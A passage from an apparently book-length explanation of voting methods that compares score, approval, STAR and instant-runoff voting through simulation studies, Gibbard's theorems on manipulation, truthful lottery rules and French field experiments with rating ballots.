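Laslier's theorem assumes that no voter is indifferent between candidates, so it doesn't fully cover this election, where C's supporters don't care whether A or B wins. Suppose instead that 20 of C's supporters slightly prefer A to B and the other 20 slightly prefer B to A. A is now the Condorcet winner, by 55 to 45 against B and by 60 to 40 against C. If the polls put A first and B second, A's supporters approve only A, and B's supporters approve only B. A still wins with 55, but only because 20 of C's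 supporters also approve A to stop B from winning. If C's supporters approve only C, the totals for A, B and C are 35, 25 and 40, and C wins. The majority who prefer A to C therefore depend on C's supporters being willing to help choose between two candidates they dislike.

Smith and Smith think that score voting reduces the problem because a voter can give her favourite a 99 and the ally a 97. If all 60 allied voters do this and C's supporters give C a 99, A gets 5,890 points, B 5,870 and C 3,960. Both allies beat C, but A leads B by only 20 points, so a single supporter of B can make B win by lowering A from 97 to 0. A's supporters can do the same to B, so exaggeration may start again.

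Moderate scores leave room for error. If all the allied voters gave the other ally only 20 points, A would have 3,965 and still beat C. Approval voters can produce nearly the same totals if six of B's 25 supporters approve A. The longer scale helps mainly because each voter can partly support an ally on her own ballot, without arranging who will approve both candidates, but she still has an incentive to withhold those points.

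Instant-runoff voting works well in this case if voters rank sincerely. Officials eliminate B and transfer 25 votes to A, who beats C by 60 to 40. Nagel recommended that researchers give this method more attention. Smith and Smith replied that it has a strategic problem of its own, since voters can sometimes do better by not ranking their favourite first. They judged from a small collection of past elections that this happens more often.

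Divided majorities can still do better under approval voting than under plurality. *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* examines majority voters who disagree because they have different information about which of two candidates is better. Under plurality, they must either reveal their information by dividing their votes or hide it by uniting behind one candidate. Approval voting gives them higher expected welfare because some can approve both candidates while others approve one. But in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, where Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues paid laboratory participants according to who won, candidates who would lose every one-on-one contest occasionally won under approval voting, as well as under plurality and the Borda count.

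### How simulations measure the loss

Individual examples can't tell us how often exaggeration does harm, so researchers simulate thousands of elections with invented voters. In 1977 Robert Weber proposed measuring a voting method's success by the share of the possible gain it delivers, which we used earlier to compare ballots:

(winner's welfare − random candidate's welfare) / (best candidate's welfare − random candidate's welfare)

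where each quantity is an average over many elections. Samuel Merrill called this share social-utility efficiency, and Jameson Quinn later called it voter satisfaction efficiency. Bayesian regret, the best candidate's average welfare minus the winner's, contains the same information. Dividing a method's regret by the regret of a random choice and subtracting the result from 1 gives Weber's measure.

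The choice of utilities matters as much as the formula. In the 55–45 example alone, C is the best candidate by raw utilities, so B scores only 23 percent and A scores −123 percent. B is the best candidate by normalized utilities, so B scores 100 percent and A scores −14 percent. Exaggeration that changes the winner from B to A is harmful on both measures, but sincere score voting, which elects B, does poorly by raw utilities and perfectly by normalized ones.

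Weber used voters' utilities as they were, while Merrill normalized them first. So with two candidates and utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, majority rule scores 81.6 percent on Weber's measure but 100 percent on Merrill's. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* warns that subtracting the welfare of a random candidate makes differences between methods look larger. In the 55–45 example, B provides 70 percent of C's raw welfare but 23 percent of the possible gain over a random candidate.

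### What the simulations found

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, measured social utility and how often each method elects the Condorcet winner. Merrill generated electorates using two models. In a random society, each voter's utilities are independent of everyone else's. In a spatial model, voters prefer the candidates nearest to them on a map of opinions. The following figures, which Accurate Democracy reproduces from Merrill, are for elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. They show the percentage of elections with a Condorcet winner in which each method elected that candidate.

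| Method | Random society | Lowest result in eight spatial models | Highest result in eight spatial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60 | 21 | 81 |
| Instant runoff | 88 | 34 | 97 |
| Approval | 67 | 73 | 84 |
| Borda count | 85 | 84 | 92 |

Plurality and instant-runoff voting do worst when the candidates are closer together than the voters are, because candidates in the crowded centre get few first-place votes. Approval voting does worse than instant-runoff voting in some models, but its results vary much less from model to model. Merrill (1985), in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, likewise found approval voting among the two methods least sensitive to changes in the assumptions. The table's percentages don't measure welfare, though. In Merrill's random society, the candidate with the highest total utility was the Condorcet winner only 78 percent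 of the time, so a method that always elected that candidate would score lower in the table's first column than instant-runoff voting.

Warren Smith, one of the two advocates who wrote about the Burr dilemma, ran a wider set of simulations in a 2000 paper on range voting. He varied the numbers of voters and candidates, the source of the voters' utilities, and the mix of honest and strategic voters. Score voting had the lowest Bayesian regret in nearly all the simulations, and plurality was almost always near the bottom. The range of conditions tested makes the result harder to dismiss as a product of one set of assumptions.

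In 2017 Quinn added more realistic voters, who form clusters of opinion and base their strategies on information from the media. The order from worst to best was still plurality, instant runoff, approval and score, but score voting no longer had a clear lead. The best method could be score voting, a Condorcet method called ranked pairs, or STAR voting, depending on the scenario. STAR adds up the scores to find two finalists, then elects the one whom more voters scored higher. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) argued for it in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*. In the 55–45 example STAR's finalists would be B and A, and A would win by 55 to 45 even if every voter were sincere. A method may resist exaggeration by ignoring strength of preference at the last step, as STAR does here.

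In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008), Aki Lehtinen compared sincere voters with strategic voters, who maximize expected utility, and counted how often each method elected the candidate with the highest total utility. Approval voting did well with both kinds of voters, and strategic voting made plurality considerably better. Strategic voting can help plurality because it lets strength of preference affect the result, even though the ballots don't record it. A voter who likes her second choice almost as much as her first will abandon a weak favourite more readily than a voter who cares only about her first.

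Durand and colleagues also measured welfare, in simulations where each voter's best and worst candidates have utilities of 1 and 0 and the middle candidate's utility is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. Large welfare losses were less common under approval voting than under plurality, whatever cutoff they used for a large loss. The advantage remained when some voters ignored the polls and always approved only their favourite, especially if these voters were no more than two thirds of the total. Even in the basic simulation, 68.1 percent of voters approved only one candidate. Approval voting can apparently avoid plurality's worst results without every voter approving several candidates.

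The largest recent study, *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2025), tested 36 voting methods in a spatial model with 15 adjustable features. Condorcet methods and the Borda count had the highest expected social utility, while instant-runoff voting and plurality did much worse. Holliday and Pacuit scored each election separately before averaging, so that elections with large differences in welfare wouldn't dominate the average. Their findings support the familiar criticism of plurality, but also show that rankings can produce high social utility with a good counting method.

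### Whether exaggerated scores still beat the alternatives

Advocates of score voting sometimes defend it with a story about a well. One system gives two people a litre of water each, and neither can cheat. Another gives them two litres each, but one person can cheat by taking half a litre from the other. The victim still ends up with 1.5 litres, so both people should prefer the second system.

Elections rarely work like this, because everyone gets the same winner and replacing one winner with another usually hurts somebody. In the 55–45 example, switching from majority rule to score voting can't make the smaller bloc worse off, because if the larger bloc exaggerates, A wins, just as under majority rule. The larger bloc could lose 2 units per voter if B wins. The effect can be much worse in the example with two allies. Exaggerated scores can elect C, although all 60 majority voters would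 prefer A, who wins with sincere rankings under instant-runoff or Condorcet rules. Score voting is therefore not guaranteed to leave everybody better off in every election, but it might still do more good on average.

We can test that claim in the model we used earlier to compare sincere ballots, which has three candidates and independent utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. When voters have no information about the race, those who exaggerate give a 10 to every candidate above their average. In the other strategic cases, polls name two front-runners, and which two they name is unrelated to voters' utilities. Each voter gives a 10 to the front-runner she prefers and a 0 to the other. She also gives the third candidate a 10 if her utility for that candidate is above the average of her utilities for the front-runners.

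| Voters' behaviour and method | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Everyone scores sincerely | 91.3% |
| A random half of the voters exaggerate scores, without polls | 89.2% |
| Everyone exaggerates scores, without polls | 87.5% |
| Everyone ranks sincerely, Borda count | 86.6% |
| The Condorcet winner wins, or a random candidate if there is none | 81.6% |
| Everyone exaggerates scores, with two arbitrary front-runners | 80.1% |
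| Everyone is sincere, plurality | 75.0% |
| Everyone is strategic, plurality or Borda, with the same front-runners | 54.4% |

The loss from exaggeration without polls is less than four percentage points, and it is even smaller when only a random half of the electorate exaggerates. Random exaggerators are on every side, so their extra influence mostly cancels out. But in the 55–45 example, 21 exaggerators on the same side are enough to change the winner.

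Arbitrary front-runners do more harm, but far less under score voting than under plurality or the Borda count. Score voters can still give the third candidate a 10, so that candidate can win. Plurality voters abandon the third candidate. Borda voters rank their preferred front-runner first and the other last, so the third candidate gets one point from every voter and finishes behind a front-runner unless there is a tie. This comparison supports the advocates of score voting if voters are equally strategic under all three methods.

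That provision matters because fully strategic score voting does worse here than a sincere Borda count, so score voting would lose its advantage if its voters exaggerated more than people who rank candidates. Strategic plurality's low figure of 54.4 percent also comes from the assumption that polls choose the front-runners arbitrarily. If the front-runners always included the Condorcet winner, strategic plurality voters would elect that candidate, raising the figure to about 81.6 percent. Score voters who followed the leader rule would elect the same candidate. Most of the gap between strategic score voting and strategic plurality in this model therefore depends on how badly the polls mislead people.

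### Utilities that a programmer invents

Simulations of this kind compare methods by the sum of voters' utilities, which favors a method that adds up sincere reports of utility. That standard is appropriate if total utility is the right goal, but the simulation can't show that it is. Someone who thinks a majority is entitled to its first choice will see Condorcet efficiency as a better test, and someone who thinks every voter has an equal claim to influence will want normalized utilities.

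The simulated voters can also make a method look better than it is. When voters' utilities are independent, people with more at stake are equally common on every side, but in the 55–45 example they are all on one side. Running more simulated elections doesn't help if none of them has this imbalance.

One response is to take the utilities from real people. *The Relative Efficiency of Approval and Condorcet Voting Procedures* (1991) used "feeling thermometer" ratings of candidates from surveys conducted around the American presidential elections of 1972 to 1984. Under several assumptions about how people would use approval ballots, approval voting and a Condorcet method produced winners with very similar average utility, while plurality winners had significantly lower average utility. Real ratings capture how opinions cluster around particular candidates, which independent random numbers miss.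 But the calculation treats one respondent's 70 degrees as equal to another's, an assumption that critics of score voting dispute.

In the 55–45 example, that disputed comparison can determine whether exaggeration does harm. Suppose the smaller bloc's range of utilities is 0.4 times the larger bloc's, so its members have utilities of 0 for A, 2.4 for B and 4 for C. Their normalized scores are unchanged, so B still wins a sincere election, and 21 exaggerators in the larger bloc can still elect A. But total welfare is now 55 × 8 + 45 × 2.4 = 548 if B wins and 550 if A wins. Exaggeration therefore raises welfare by 2, whereas it reduced welfare by 2,590 when the smaller bloc's range was ten times the larger bloc's.

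## Whether a voting rule can reward sincere ratings

Strategic voters exaggerate under score voting because they get better results that way. When there are three or more candidates, no rule that leaves out chance can reward every voter for rating sincerely. Rules that use chance can, but they often elect poor candidates. Other rules only weaken the incentive to exaggerate, and each involves a trade-off.

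### Gibbard's theorems

Allan Gibbard proved the basic negative result in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). It covers any procedure in which people choose actions and those actions determine an outcome. An action is dominant for a voter if no other action would give her a better result, whatever everyone else does. When chance plays no part and at least three outcomes are possible, such a procedure can guarantee every voter a dominant action, whatever her preferences, only if one voter is a dictator who can secure any outcome.

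The theorem covers rating ballots because an action can be anything, including a list of scores. In the 55–45 example, a voter in the smaller bloc likes C best and A least. If A leads B by 8 points before she votes and C is far behind, she can elect B only by giving B a 9 or a 10. If B leads C by 8 points and A is far behind, she can elect C only by giving B a 0 or a 1. The two cases require different scores for B, so she has no dominant ballot.

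Adding chance to a voting rule can remove the incentive to misreport, but only a limited set of rules achieves this. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that use rankings to set each candidate's probability of winning. He proved that any such rule that never rewards misreporting is a random mixture of simpler rules, in each of which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two candidates can win. For example, officials could draw a ballot at random and elect its top candidate, or draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them.

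Gibbard called these examples unattractive. In the 55–45 example, drawing a ballot elects A with probability 55 percent and C with probability 45 percent. Members of the larger bloc have an expected utility of 5.5 and members of the smaller bloc 45, while B would give them 8 and 60. Everyone would rather have B for certain, but B can't win because nobody ranks B first. Gibbard proved that with three or more candidates, any rule that never rewards misreporting and never produces a lottery that everybody likes less than some other lottery must be a dictatorship.

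Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result about mixtures to every kind of ballot that gives each voter a finite number of choices, including scores from 0 to 10. The extension doesn't cover rules under which voters report exact utilities, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen noted that nobody had yet found a general description of the truthful rules of that kind.

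### What truthfulness costs

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen call a rule truthful if a voter maximizes her expected utility by reporting her true utilities, whatever the other voters report. They asked what share of the best candidate's normalized welfare a truthful rule can guarantee. With two candidates, majority vote is truthful and guarantees 100 percent.

Electing a random voter's favourite is truthful because a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she does best by having named her favourite. But with three candidates and many voters, this rule guarantees only about half of the best possible welfare. Suppose half of 100 voters like A best, the other half like C best, and everyone has a utility of 0.99 for B. Electing B would give a welfare of 99, but the rule always elects A or C, and either gives about 50. As the number of candidates m grows, the guarantee shrinks in proportion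 to 1/m, which is no better than the rate for choosing a candidate at random.

Electing a random voter's favourite looks better if voters and candidates have positions on a map and the aim is to keep the distances between voters and the winner small. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that the rule's distortion is then slightly below 3, which is lower than that of any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance.

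Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved that no truthful rule can guarantee 94 percent of the best normalized welfare when there are at least three candidates and three voters. Their proof uses this election:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Second voter | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Third voter | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Welfare** | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To reach 94 percent of 2.3, a rule must elect X with a probability of at least 54 percent. The first voter's expected utility is then at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838. Now suppose she reports a utility of almost 0 for X. The reported welfare of X falls to 1.6, so Y looks best with 2, and the rule must deliver at least 1.88:

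1.6 × p(X) + 2 × p(Y) + p(Z) ≥ 1.88

The three probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0.6 × p(X) + p(Y) ≥ 0.88. Her true expected utility, 0.7 × p(X) + p(Y), is therefore at least 0.88, which is more than 0.838. Any rule that meets the 94 percent target in both cases rewards her for exaggerating.

The real limit may be well below 94 percent. For three candidates and a large number of voters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found these bounds on the best possible guarantee:

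| What a truthful rule uses | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| One random voter's ranking | 61.0% | 61.1% |
| Everyone's rankings | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| One random voter's ratings | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Everyone's ratings | 66.0% | 94.0% |

Ratings from a single voter therefore allow a better guarantee than rankings from the whole electorate. This is good evidence that ratings contain useful information even when voters can lie, though the advantage may be only a few percentage points.

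### A lottery that makes sincere ratings optimal

The rule that exceeds 66 percent relies on the quadratic lottery, which Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, designed for one person and three options. Officials draw one ballot, on which the voter has given her best candidate a 1, her worst a 0 and the middle one a rating of x. They then hold a lottery with these probabilities:

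- best candidate: (4 − x²)/6
- middle candidate: (1 + 2x)/6
- worst candidate: (1 − x)²/6

If her true utility for the middle candidate is u, her expected utility is

(4 − x²)/6 + u × (1 + 2x)/6 = (4 + u + u² − (x − u)²)/6

Only the last term depends on x, and it is smallest when x equals u. A sincere rating is therefore her single best choice.

This works because raising x a little takes probability from the best and worst candidates in the ratio x to 1 − x and gives it to the middle one. The voter swaps a lottery that elects her best candidate with probability x, and her worst otherwise, for the certainty of the middle candidate. She gains as long as x is below u, the probability at which she is indifferent between the two. In choosing her rating, she answers von Neumann and Morgenstern's question, and her answer affects who is likely to be elected. A member of the smaller bloc, who places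 B 0.6 of the way from her worst candidate to her best, expects a normalized utility of 0.827 if she rates B at 0.6, 0.8 if she gives B a 1, and 0.767 if she gives B a 0.

If the 100 voters in the 55–45 example report sincerely, the quadratic lottery elects A with probability 32 percent, B with 40 percent and C with 28 percent. On average, this gives 83 percent of B's normalized welfare, compared with 71 percent for electing a random voter's favourite. In the worst case, the quadratic lottery guarantees about 61.8 percent. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen raised this guarantee above 66 percent by using the quadratic lottery 71 percent of the time and electing a random voter's favourite the rest of the time.

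The method would still be a strange way to choose a president, because officials ignore every ballot but one and the candidate with the highest total often loses. The incentive to rate sincerely is also weak. If officials draw her ballot, a voter who rated B 0.1 too high loses only 0.01/6 of her range of utility. Feige and Tennenholtz add that a sincere voter may regret her ratings if her worst candidate wins, because giving the middle one a 1 would have made this impossible. They suggest using the method for small problems instead, such as finding out how much airline passengers value different seats.

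### Many candidates

Truthful rules do much worse when there are many candidates. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen guaranteed a share of at least 0.37/m^(3/4), with a rule that usually picks a candidate at random and otherwise picks one from a random voter's √m favourites. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2019) improved the rate to 1/m^(2/3). Half the time, Lee's rule elects a random voter's favourite, and otherwise it chooses at random from a random voter's m^(1/3) favourites.

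No truthful rule based on rankings, or on one random voter's ratings, can improve on Lee's rate. The obstacle is candidates whom many people like but nobody puts near the top. Suppose a truthful rule uses one voter's ballot and treats all candidates alike. If that ballot puts ten candidates above X, then X can have at most a 1 in 11 chance of winning. Otherwise X would have a better chance than at least one of the ten, and the voter could gain by swapping X with that candidate on the ballot.

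We can adapt Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's proof to an election with 1,000 candidates, one of whom is X. Each of the other 999 has one voter who likes only that candidate and ranks X last. Another 99 voters like X almost as much as their favourites, but each ranks a different ten candidates above X. The welfare of X is about 99, and no other candidate's is much above 2. A rule of this kind elects X less than 1 percent of the time, so it delivers at most about 3 percent of the best possible welfare.

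Requiring a voting rule to be truthful makes the loss grow like m^(2/3), rather than the √m that a lottery can achieve when voters rank sincerely. Lee writes that no better truthful scheme is possible, but the proof doesn't cover rules that combine several voters' ratings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen left open how well such rules could perform.

### When voters know only the odds

A truthful rule makes sincere voting optimal even for a voter who knows everybody else's ballot. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement. It requires sincere voting to be optimal on average for a voter who knows only how likely the others are to hold various preferences, provided that they vote sincerely.

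*Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) assumes that voters' preferences are independent and that nobody expects any candidate to be more popular than another. The best rule based on rankings then again gives each place points equal to its average utility, and voters have no reason to misreport their order. A Borda voter may want to put a strong rival last, but here she doesn't know which rivals are strong.

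Kim then proved that if there are at least five voters, whose utilities all come from the same distribution, some incentive-compatible rule that uses strength of preference gives higher expected welfare than every rule based on rankings. With three candidates, each voter ranks them and says whether her second choice falls above or below a cutoff between her first and her last. Officials give the second choice one of two fixed scores, depending on her answer. They set the cutoff where a voter would be indifferent between the two scores, so voters on either side of it prefer to answer truthfully.

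Kim illustrates the method with two voters whose utility for their second choice is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The cutoff is about 0.71, and the two scores are about 0.85 and 0.35. The voters' expected total utility is 1.625, compared with 1.583 under the Borda count. Officials who knew the exact utilities could achieve 1.639, so one extra yes-or-no answer closes three quarters of the gap between the Borda count and that maximum.

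The same idea works in the large three-candidate electorate that we used to compare ballots. Voters there give their second choice either 0.25 or 0.75, with the cutoff at 0.5. This rule delivers 90.1 percent of the possible gain, close to the 91.3 percent for exact sincere scores and better than the 87.5 percent for score voting when everyone exaggerates without polls. Removing the extreme scores for second choices helps because voters who want to exaggerate can go only as far as 0.25 or 0.75, which is about what their sincere scores would be on average.

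A single informative poll can remove the incentive to rate sincerely. Once a voter learns that her second and last choices are the front-runners, she will choose the higher score for her second choice, however little she likes that candidate. Kim shows that the Borda count also stops being incentive compatible if voters expect two of the three candidates to be popular. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) proved that every incentive-compatible rule satisfying a certain continuity condition depends only on rankings, so Kim's rule must violate that condition.

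Kim reports that with two candidates, no incentive-compatible rule beats the best weighted majority vote, which may give some voters more weight than others. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) requires the rule to treat all voters alike, although their preferences can come from different distributions. Under this requirement, a majority vote is still best with two voters, but with three or more, using strength of preference sometimes gives higher welfare than any rule based only on which candidate each voter prefers.

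### Making strong preferences costly to claim

A voter can call every issue vital if she gives up nothing by doing so. Under storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, each voter gets one vote per decision and may save it for a later one. In the earlier example of the town that votes on its library's opening hours and on demolishing a street, if 40 residents of the street save their library votes, they can cast 80 votes against demolition and defeat 60 neighbours who cast one each. The residents show that they care more about the street by giving up their say on the library.

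But the neighbours have 120 votes between them. If they guess what the residents are doing, they can move 21 votes from the library to the street and win there by 81 to 80. Storable votes therefore still reward voters for correctly predicting how others will vote.

Voters have less opportunity for this kind of strategy over a longer series of decisions. Kim cites a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, who linked many decisions and required each person's reports to match the known distribution of her preferences. For example, a voter who may call only a tenth of the issues vital has good reason to choose the ones that are vital to her.

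Under quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, a voter pays v² credits for v votes on an issue, so each extra vote costs more than the last. Her best strategy is to buy votes in proportion to her stake in the issue times the chance that one vote decides it. If she has 100 credits and two issues are equally close, with stakes in the ratio 3 to 4, she should buy 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which cost 36 + 64 = 100 credits. If every vote cost one credit, she would spend all 100 on the issue with the larger stake, for the same reason that strategic score voters use only the top and bottom scores.

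An equal budget of credits still can't show that one person has more at stake than another across all the issues. In a single contest between A and C, everyone would spend all their credits, and the 55 would defeat the 45. If voters paid with money instead, and utilities in the 55–45 example were in dollars, each member of the smaller bloc would buy ten times as many votes, and C would win. But rich people would then buy more votes than poor people who cared just as much. Groups can also cheat, whether votes are bought with credits or money. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but two people who agree to buy five each pay only 50 between them.

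### Medians and runoffs

Majority judgment elects the candidate with the highest median grade, which reduces the effect of extreme grades. Suppose three voters grade X at 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and Y at 9, 2 and 6. The medians are 7 for X and 6 for Y, so X wins. The first and third voters prefer Y, and either can elect Y by changing one grade. The first can lower X from 8 to 0, which reduces X's median to 3, or the third can raise Y from 6 to 10, which increases Y's median to 9.

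When medians decide the winner, a voter who prefers the loser cannot both lower the winner's median and raise the loser's. To do both, she must have graded the winner at or above the winner's median and the loser at or below the loser's median. But then she would have given the winner the higher grade and would have no reason to interfere. Under score voting, a voter who prefers the loser can usually lower the winner's total and raise the loser's.

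In the 55–45 example, the median sincere grades are 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, so A wins and the smaller bloc can't change the result. The larger bloc gains nothing by exaggerating because its favorite, A, already wins. STAR voting's runoff also elects A, so both rules lose the extra welfare that B would provide.

The runoff does give voters a reason to score candidates differently. Someone who gives both finalists a 10 has no say in the runoff, but she would have a full vote if she gave one of them a 9. Strategic ballots under STAR are therefore more likely to show a voter's order of preference, although a 9 may still greatly overstate how much she likes her second choice.

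STAR can also replace exaggeration with order reversal, as in this election with 100 voters:

| Sincere scores | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 45 voters | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Each of 40 voters | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of 15 voters | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 650 | 745 | 150 |

Q wins under both score voting and STAR. Under score voting, the 45 voters can elect P by giving Q a 0, which lowers Q's total to 475. Under STAR, Q would still reach the runoff and beat P by 55 to 45. To elect P, the 45 must also score R, their least favourite candidate, above Q, their second choice. If they give R a 9, R's total rises to 555 and R replaces Q in the runoff, where P wins by 85 to 15.

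## How voters use rating and approval ballots in practice

The harm that exaggeration does to score voting depends on how many voters exaggerate, which we can only learn by watching people vote. Most of the evidence comes from France, where researchers have set up experimental ballot boxes beside the official ones during presidential elections. Economists have also run small laboratory elections in which they paid participants according to who won. Two American cities have used approval ballots to choose officials.

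### Two ballots from the same voter

During the first round of the French presidential election on 22 April 2012, researchers invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to try other voting methods, and 2,340 accepted. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) explain in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* that each participant filled in both an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten candidates. The score ballot ran from 0 to 2 at one station in Saint-Étienne, from −1 to 1 at two stations in Louvigny, a small town near Caen, and from 0 to 20 at two stations in Strasbourg. Participants voted anonymously, and the researchers asked them to treat the ballots like real ones.

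A voter's two ballots contradict each other if she approves X and not Y but gives Y the higher score. This happened on 3.8 percent of the paired ballots in Saint-Étienne, 3.4 percent in Louvigny and 8.9 percent in Strasbourg. The test is fairly demanding, because a voter who approves two or three of ten candidates reveals 16 or 21 preferences, and her scores could reverse any of them. Strasbourg's finer scale made contradictions easier, since voters with only three scores to choose from often have to give two candidates the same one, which does not count as a contradiction. Most of the contradictions in Strasbourg were slight, and some participants complained that such a fine scale was hard to use.

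Voters' order of preference therefore seems stable across the two ballots. Scores couldn't record utilities without this stability, but it doesn't show that they do. Someone who approves only her favourite could, consistently with that approval, score three candidates 20, 19 and 0 or 20, 1 and 0, and comparing the two ballots doesn't show which scores are closer to her utilities. Participants also filled in both ballots on the same occasion, so they could make them agree.

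The short scales hid some preferences. On almost a third of the consistent ballots with three levels, the voter gave the same score to a candidate she approved and one she didn't. With 21 levels, only 9 percent of ballots had such a tie. But about two thirds of the scores on the 21-level scale were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and 0 alone made up 42 percent. Baujard and colleagues suggest that nine levels would suit most voters better.

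A score from 0 to 20 carries 4.4 bits of information if voters use every number equally often. With the frequencies from Strasbourg, it carries at most about 3.3 bits, compared with 1.4 for the scores from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne. The longer scale recorded finer distinctions, although some of them may have been random.

Ratings on the 21-point scale followed nearly the same overall pattern as those on the scale from 0 to 2. When Baujard and colleagues merged the 21 scores into three equal groups, 60 percent of the ratings fell in the lowest group, 23 percent in the middle and 17 percent in the highest. The shares for the scale from 0 to 2 were 61, 22 and 17 percent.

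One exception was Eva Joly, the Green candidate. 62 percent of voters gave her a 0 on the short scale, but only 52 percent put her in the lowest group on the long one. Baujard and colleagues point out that French schools mark work out of 20 and often treat 10 as the pass mark. They think many voters found her ideas interesting without wanting to vote for her, and so gave her a score just below 10. If so, these voters were applying a school convention that was not printed on the ballot.

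### What a minus sign changes

Voters in 2012 used the scales from 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1 differently, which voters who simply normalized their utilities would not have done. The table shows each candidate's average score, with their rank in brackets, after adding 1 to every score on the scale from −1 to 1.

| | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores −1, 0, 1, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 0.94 (1st) | 1.14 (1st) |
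| Nicolas Sarkozy | 0.85 (3rd) | 0.90 (4th) |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.67 (5th) | 0.66 (8th) |
| Eva Joly | 0.46 (6th) | 0.83 (5th) |
| Philippe Poutou | 0.32 (7th) | 0.72 (6th) |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan | 0.32 (8th) | 0.66 (7th) |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.12 (10th) | 0.51 (10th) |
| **Average of all ten candidates** | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Le Pen's average hardly moved, but she dropped from fifth to eighth because three minor candidates overtook her. On the scale with a negative score, 23 percent of voters gave her the top score but 57 percent gave her the bottom score, compared with 11 percent and 40 percent for Poutou. With the bottom score at −1 and the middle at 0, the top score would have to be worth at least 7.5 points for Le Pen to pass all the minor candidates again.

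Part of this change comes from how the researchers counted blanks, not from how voters felt about negative numbers. In 2012 they scored an unmarked candidate as 0 on every scale. Zero is the lowest score on the scale from 0 to 2 but the middle score on the scale from −1 to 1, so little-known candidates, whom many voters leave blank, gained automatically in Louvigny. The ballots don't show which zeros voters wrote and which were blanks.

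We can still put a limit on how much the blanks explain. On both three-level scales, after the adjustment,

average score = 1 − share of bottom scores + share of top scores

The share of bottom scores fell from 61 to 39 percent between the two scales, and the share of top scores rose from 17 to 21 percent. Blanks can move a score only from the bottom to the middle, so they could explain up to 0.22 of the 0.26 increase in the average score. The remaining 0.04 comes from top scores, which voters have to mark themselves.

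The approval ballots suggest why voters in Louvigny gave more top scores. On the scale from −1 to 1 used there, 73 percent of voters approved only candidates to whom they had given a 1, the top score. In Saint-Étienne, 53 percent approved at least one candidate with a 1, the middle score, but none with a 0. Voters in both places seem to have felt that a candidate they supported deserved a positive number, and in Louvigny the only positive number was the top score.

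Location also complicates the comparison, because each scale was used in only one town. To make the towns comparable, Baujard and colleagues weighted the ballots so that participants' official votes matched the national result, which they could do for only 1,294 participants. Few of Le Pen's supporters in Strasbourg took part, so each of them counted for as much as 16 of Joly's. This weighting can't correct for other differences between the towns, and it lets a few people greatly affect a candidate's average.

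### A randomized comparison

In the 2017 experiment, Baujard and colleagues fixed both problems by counting blanks as the lowest score and randomly assigning voters at the same polling station to different scales. Besides the 1,016 ballots from Strasbourg, they analysed 661 from Hérouville-Saint-Clair in Normandy, where voters scored the 11 candidates either from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5.

The minus sign still mattered in Strasbourg, but less than the 2012 figures suggested. With three levels, the average score across all candidates rose from 0.52 to 0.66 after adjustment, about half the 2012 increase. Cheminade, who was running again, rose from 0.14 to 0.37. Le Pen's change from 0.15 to 0.18 was too small to distinguish from chance. Many voters who didn't support an obscure candidate seem to have been unwilling to give him a −1, but willing to give one to Le Pen.

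Even the winner among these participants differed between the scale from 0 to 2 and the scale from −1 to 1. Jean-Luc Mélenchon beat Benoît Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 on the first, and Hamon beat Mélenchon by 1.28 to 1.21 on the second. Chance could explain this reversal, because each scale had only about 250 voters and Mélenchon led on both of the four-level scales. The evidence for the minor candidates' gains is much stronger.

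The length of the scale mattered less. In Hérouville, voters approved 23 percent of candidates on average. They put 22 percent in the upper half of the 0–3 scale and 23 percent in the upper half of the 0–5 scale. We would expect this if voters approve the candidates they rate above the middle of the scale, as Hillinger proposed, but the totals could also match if individual voters set their thresholds elsewhere and the differences cancelled out.

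Longer scales helped candidates whom the media rarely covered. Jean Lassalle received 5 percent of the possible approvals, 10 percent of the possible points on a 0-to-3 scale, and 12 percent on a 0-to-5 scale. Voters who wouldn't approve him could still give him a point or two. Popular candidates lost a little because many voters who approved them gave them less than the top score. Among those who approved Emmanuel Macron, 44 percent gave him a moderate score on the 0-to-3 scale and 73 percent on the 0-to-5 scale.

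### Few voters exaggerate, but they use the scale unequally

The Hérouville ballots also show how many voters gave every candidate either the top or the bottom score, as the theory of strategic voting predicts.

| Share of voters who | Scores 0 to 3 | Scores 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 11 candidates a top or bottom score | 11.7% | 4.5% |
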